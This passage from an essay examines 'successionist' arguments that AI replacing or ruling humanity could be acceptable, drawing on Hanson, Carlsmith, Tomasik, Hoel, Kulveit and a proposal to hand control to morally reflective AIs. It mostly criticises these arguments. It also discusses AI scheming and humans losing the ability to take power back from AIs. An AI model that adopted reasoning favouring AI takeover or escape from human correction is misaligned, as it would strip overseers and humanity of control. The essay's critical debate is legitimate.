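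Hanson compares this to banning people from leaving Earth on the grounds that people in space will one day outnumber those on Earth and could even kill them. He replies that there are no space people yet to be hostile to, and that they would be everybody's descendants. He allows one exception, for those who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. With AI, that exception covers nearly everyone, since almost all parents can expect their children to be less suited than AIs to competing with superhuman minds.

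An AI that displaces people also does poorly by Hanson's own standards. He admits that his definition of "descendant" is so broad that it includes a pebble that someone else's pebble has knocked along. He therefore lists four traits that make some descendants more worth indulging: they inherit more from us, need our support, are likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to our other descendants. An AI that left no room for human children would fail badly on the last of these.

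A reader of his post raises a more basic objection. Many people care about having human descendants, and stretching the word to cover AI does not transfer that concern to it. It is also unclear why an evolutionary mistake should be a moral one. People who use contraception forgo offspring in the ordinary sense, and few of them think they are doing wrong.

Hanson's second argument, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, is that humanity's descendants would not share our values even if nobody built AI. He assumes that culture can shape people in very different ways, that cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that both will change more than 50 times faster within about a century. At 50 times today's speed, someone who lived to 80 would see 4,000 years' worth of change. Old people would live alongside more powerful young people whose values they found incomprehensible.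 *AI is Acceleration* adds that descendants have usually won their conflicts with living ancestors, and that stopping them would require powers over them that no generation has had.

Commenters have replied that this treats a change in values and being killed as the same loss. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* includes the observation that people often have different values from their ancestors but do not typically have both the ability and the desire to exterminate them. *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* mocks the idea that, since future humans may not keep our values, we should be fairly content for AIs to murder us in the next decade. Hanson responds by asking how sure people are that human descendants would stay peaceful if culture changed that fast. But if human descendants are more likely to be violent than people think, that is a reason to worry about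 them too.

Carlsmith is more sympathetic, and thinks Hanson has noticed something uncomfortable about wanting to control the values of everyone who comes later. But he argues that if Hanson is right, and future humans' values will drift until their world seems worthless to us even after we have understood it and reflected on it, then caring whether the future is good gives us a reason to exert more influence over it. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Yet on his account, reasoning played little part in how values changed, so the Greeks would have been horrified by us even on reflection. If people follow the advice to be as relaxed as the Greeks, they would therefore be accepting a future that would horrify them.

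Hanson also accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, as people have done to foreigners. Carlsmith answers that tolerance does not require people to ignore signs that a stranger is likely to kill them. He adds that many of the people most worried about AI would readily care about the welfare of a conscious AI. He still has misgivings about control and wants any influence over the future to leave room for moral progress that people today would come to endorse.

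Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that influence of this kind can last. He gives the example of our fish ancestors hundreds of millions of years ago. Each generation resembled the one before and, if fish could have judged such things, might have said that it had passed on its goals. Yet their human descendants now care about worshipping Jesus and national prestige. Tomasik expects AI to diverge even more, because biology does not constrain it, and he does not think the powers controlling the galaxy in a million years will care what humans valued around the year 2000. He accepts that better engineering and cooperation could reduce the drift, but doubts that people will cooperate well enough.

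Tomasik would prefer that nobody colonised space, because more minds could mean more suffering, and he does not conclude that people should welcome what comes. The prospect of drift also doesn't make the next century less important. Even if what people value will eventually be lost, there is still reason to prevent an earlier disaster, especially one that would harm people living at the time.

### Preferring humans

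Some people reject succession because they are on humanity's side. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that keeping humanity human should be a basic aim, alongside preventing its extinction. A future civilisation passes his "Shakespeare test" if it still contains the kinds of people and relationships that Shakespeare wrote about and can still appreciate him. Hoel thinks three popular futures would fail: genetically engineered superhumans, intelligent but unconscious machines, and human minds merged into a single mind. He prefers a fourth, in which people may live for centuries and settle the galaxy but still fall in love, quarrel and grieve, even though it would also contain racism and war.

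One of Hoel's reasons, close to Vinge's, is that human ethics would not fit a future of minds that can copy themselves without limit. But if nobody can judge such a future, it is hard to see how Hoel can call it a horror. The most he can infer is that people have no grounds to choose it, which resembles Roden's posthuman impasse.

Successionists can also argue that if apes had applied the same test, and insisted that the future remain recognisable to apes, they would have prevented Shakespeare. One of Hoel's readers goes further and says that humanness is the first thing to get rid of, because people drive other species to extinction and choose small conveniences now over preventing catastrophes later.

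Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from AI as "speciesist", according to Lovely. The charge would be fair against someone who thought it acceptable to torture a conscious AI, but it is less fair against someone who merely wants their own kind to continue. A father who saves his daughter from a fire before a stranger's child does not think the other child worthless. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar case in an essay published in 2006, in which he imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until someone removes the humans. He thought the only question left for a human would be which side they were on.

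Partiality toward humans also has limits. A reader of *Why I Am Not a Successionist* argues that an inborn preference for humans needs some further endorsement, since he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. He can imagine creatures that people would love more than they love one another, because the creatures deserved it more. But before accepting a successor, he would want to meet it and feel something like what he feels when he watches a child play.

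A comment on *Alignment and Succession* defends a form of succession that does not try to maximise intelligence or any other quantity. The commenter imagines a forest better than many existing ones and would be happy for it to replace them, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. This moderates the second premise of the argument, since a better thing need not replace everything else. The example again leaves out the villagers' complaint, because trees do not mind being replaced.

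### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit considers succession wrong and dangerous, but he spends most of his essay examining why people find the idea attractive, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. It is also sad to think about becoming obsolete and frightening to think about extinction. An ideology in which the end of human dominance is a triumph relieves the conflict, the sadness and the fear. Builders who accept it can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good.

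Kulveit thinks people can assemble such an ideology from familiar ideas, including guilt about what humans have done to animals, the fight against prejudice, and the thought that children should inherit the world. The ancestor comparison fits easily with these ideas, though he does not discuss it.

Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation that shows something like this in a milder form. Someone who builds AI at one of the large companies told her, sounding resigned, that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. After living in San Francisco for three weeks, Teslo had the impression that this way of thinking was common there.

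One commenter objected that Kulveit should have answered the successionists' arguments before explaining them psychologically, and that somebody could write nearly the same essay about fear of AI. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about ideas of doom. The commenter is right that a comforting belief can be true. The essay is most useful to people who work for an AI company and have just found the ancestor comparison persuasive, because it gives them a reason to check the argument again.

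### Cases between a cell and an AI

The single-celled ancestor differs from living humans in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. Intermediate cases can separate these differences.

The apes that humans descend from could suffer, and they cared for their young, so unlike a cell they had interests. Their evolution into humans did not in itself harm any of them, because each mother raised offspring much like herself. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* accepts this kind of change. It contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over.

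The story changes two things at once, since the llamas are not the chimps' descendants and the llamas also sterilise the chimps. Varying each one separately gives four cases.

| | Successors leave the chimps to live as they like | Successors sterilise the chimps |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants of the chimps | Little to object to | Wrong, even though family did it |
| Clever llamas | Little to object to | Wrong |

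How the successors treat the older population seems to matter much more than whether they are related to it. Kinship might still matter when the possible successors are otherwise equally good. If the chimps were certain to die out from a disease, they might reasonably prefer that their own altered descendants, rather than the llamas, lived on.

The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which its author edits her own genes one at a time until she becomes her own remote descendant. She thinks she might agree to this if she could reflect on every step and approve of it. Tomasik's fish example shows the limit of that safeguard, since the first generation could be appalled by the last even if each generation approved of the next.

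**Great-grandparents with different morals.** Many people born around 1900 would have been shocked by what their great-grandchildren accept, such as divorce or marriage between two men. Most of those great-grandchildren are glad that nobody could freeze morality in 1900. This is Hanson's best case, because the older generation had real values and lost. But they lost slowly, largely to people they had raised and could argue with, and both sides still agreed about a great deal, including that children should be fed and that murder is wrong. Suppose instead that people with the better morals had arrived all at once and painlessly killed everyone who disagreed. Almost nobody would defend that, even though the newcomers' views on marriage would be just as good. A successor's better values therefore don't justify every means of succeeding.

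**An AI without experience.** If an AI that felt nothing replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy what it did, even if it kept all human knowledge, built magnificent structures around distant stars and proved theorems forever. Hoel calls this the extinction of the light of consciousness, and says that such an AI would appreciate Shakespeare no more than a wall with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE" painted on it. Many successionists would agree that this outcome would be a disaster. Faggella's interview *Martin Rees* is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and Sutton spoke to Jacobin about consciousness continuing.

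An unconscious AI could be as far beyond humans in ability as humans are beyond a cell, and its future would still be worth almost nothing by most people's standards. The ancestor comparison describes growth in what living things can do, but the second premise requires growth in value.

Nobody has a reliable test for experience, either, so humans could be succeeded by AI without knowing whether it was conscious. Hoel argues that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, and cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18% of philosophers thought that the rule-follower in John Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. The survey asked about understanding, which may not be the same as consciousness, and it did not settle which machines have either. Hanson agrees that people have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. He sees this as another problem that people would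 face later even without AI, since those who altered their brains enough could also stop being conscious without anyone noticing.

### Handing over on conditions

The case for giving AI the leading role would then be strongest if AIs had experience and good values, humans came to no harm, and someone had tested all this first. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for roughly such a future. AIs could be cleverer and quicker than people, and also more virtuous, since evolution did not shape them for selfish ends. They could also answer moral questions that people have failed to settle. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without a deliberate handover would have less than a hundredth of the value of the best one, because people seldom try to find out what is best and often ignore what they find.

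The essay sets conditions for the handover. Strong evidence must show that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs must also be stable in what they want but willing to change their minds for good reasons. They should first succeed at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Humans might keep the resources in nearby space, while AIs decide what to do with the rest.

This argument depends on what people can learn about particular AI systems before trusting them, and doesn't rely on the comparison with a single-celled ancestor. Current tests have missed serious faults. The estimate of a hundredth is also a guess, and it assumes that the AIs would find moral answers that humans had good reason to accept.

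Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to AIs with representative democracy, in which people let others decide for them. One proposal is to give AIs political rights and let them gain control as their numbers grow. But if AIs could vote, whoever could make the most copies of one could win an election. And voters can dismiss a representative, but humans who had handed the legal system to far more capable AIs would probably need those AIs' agreement to get it back.
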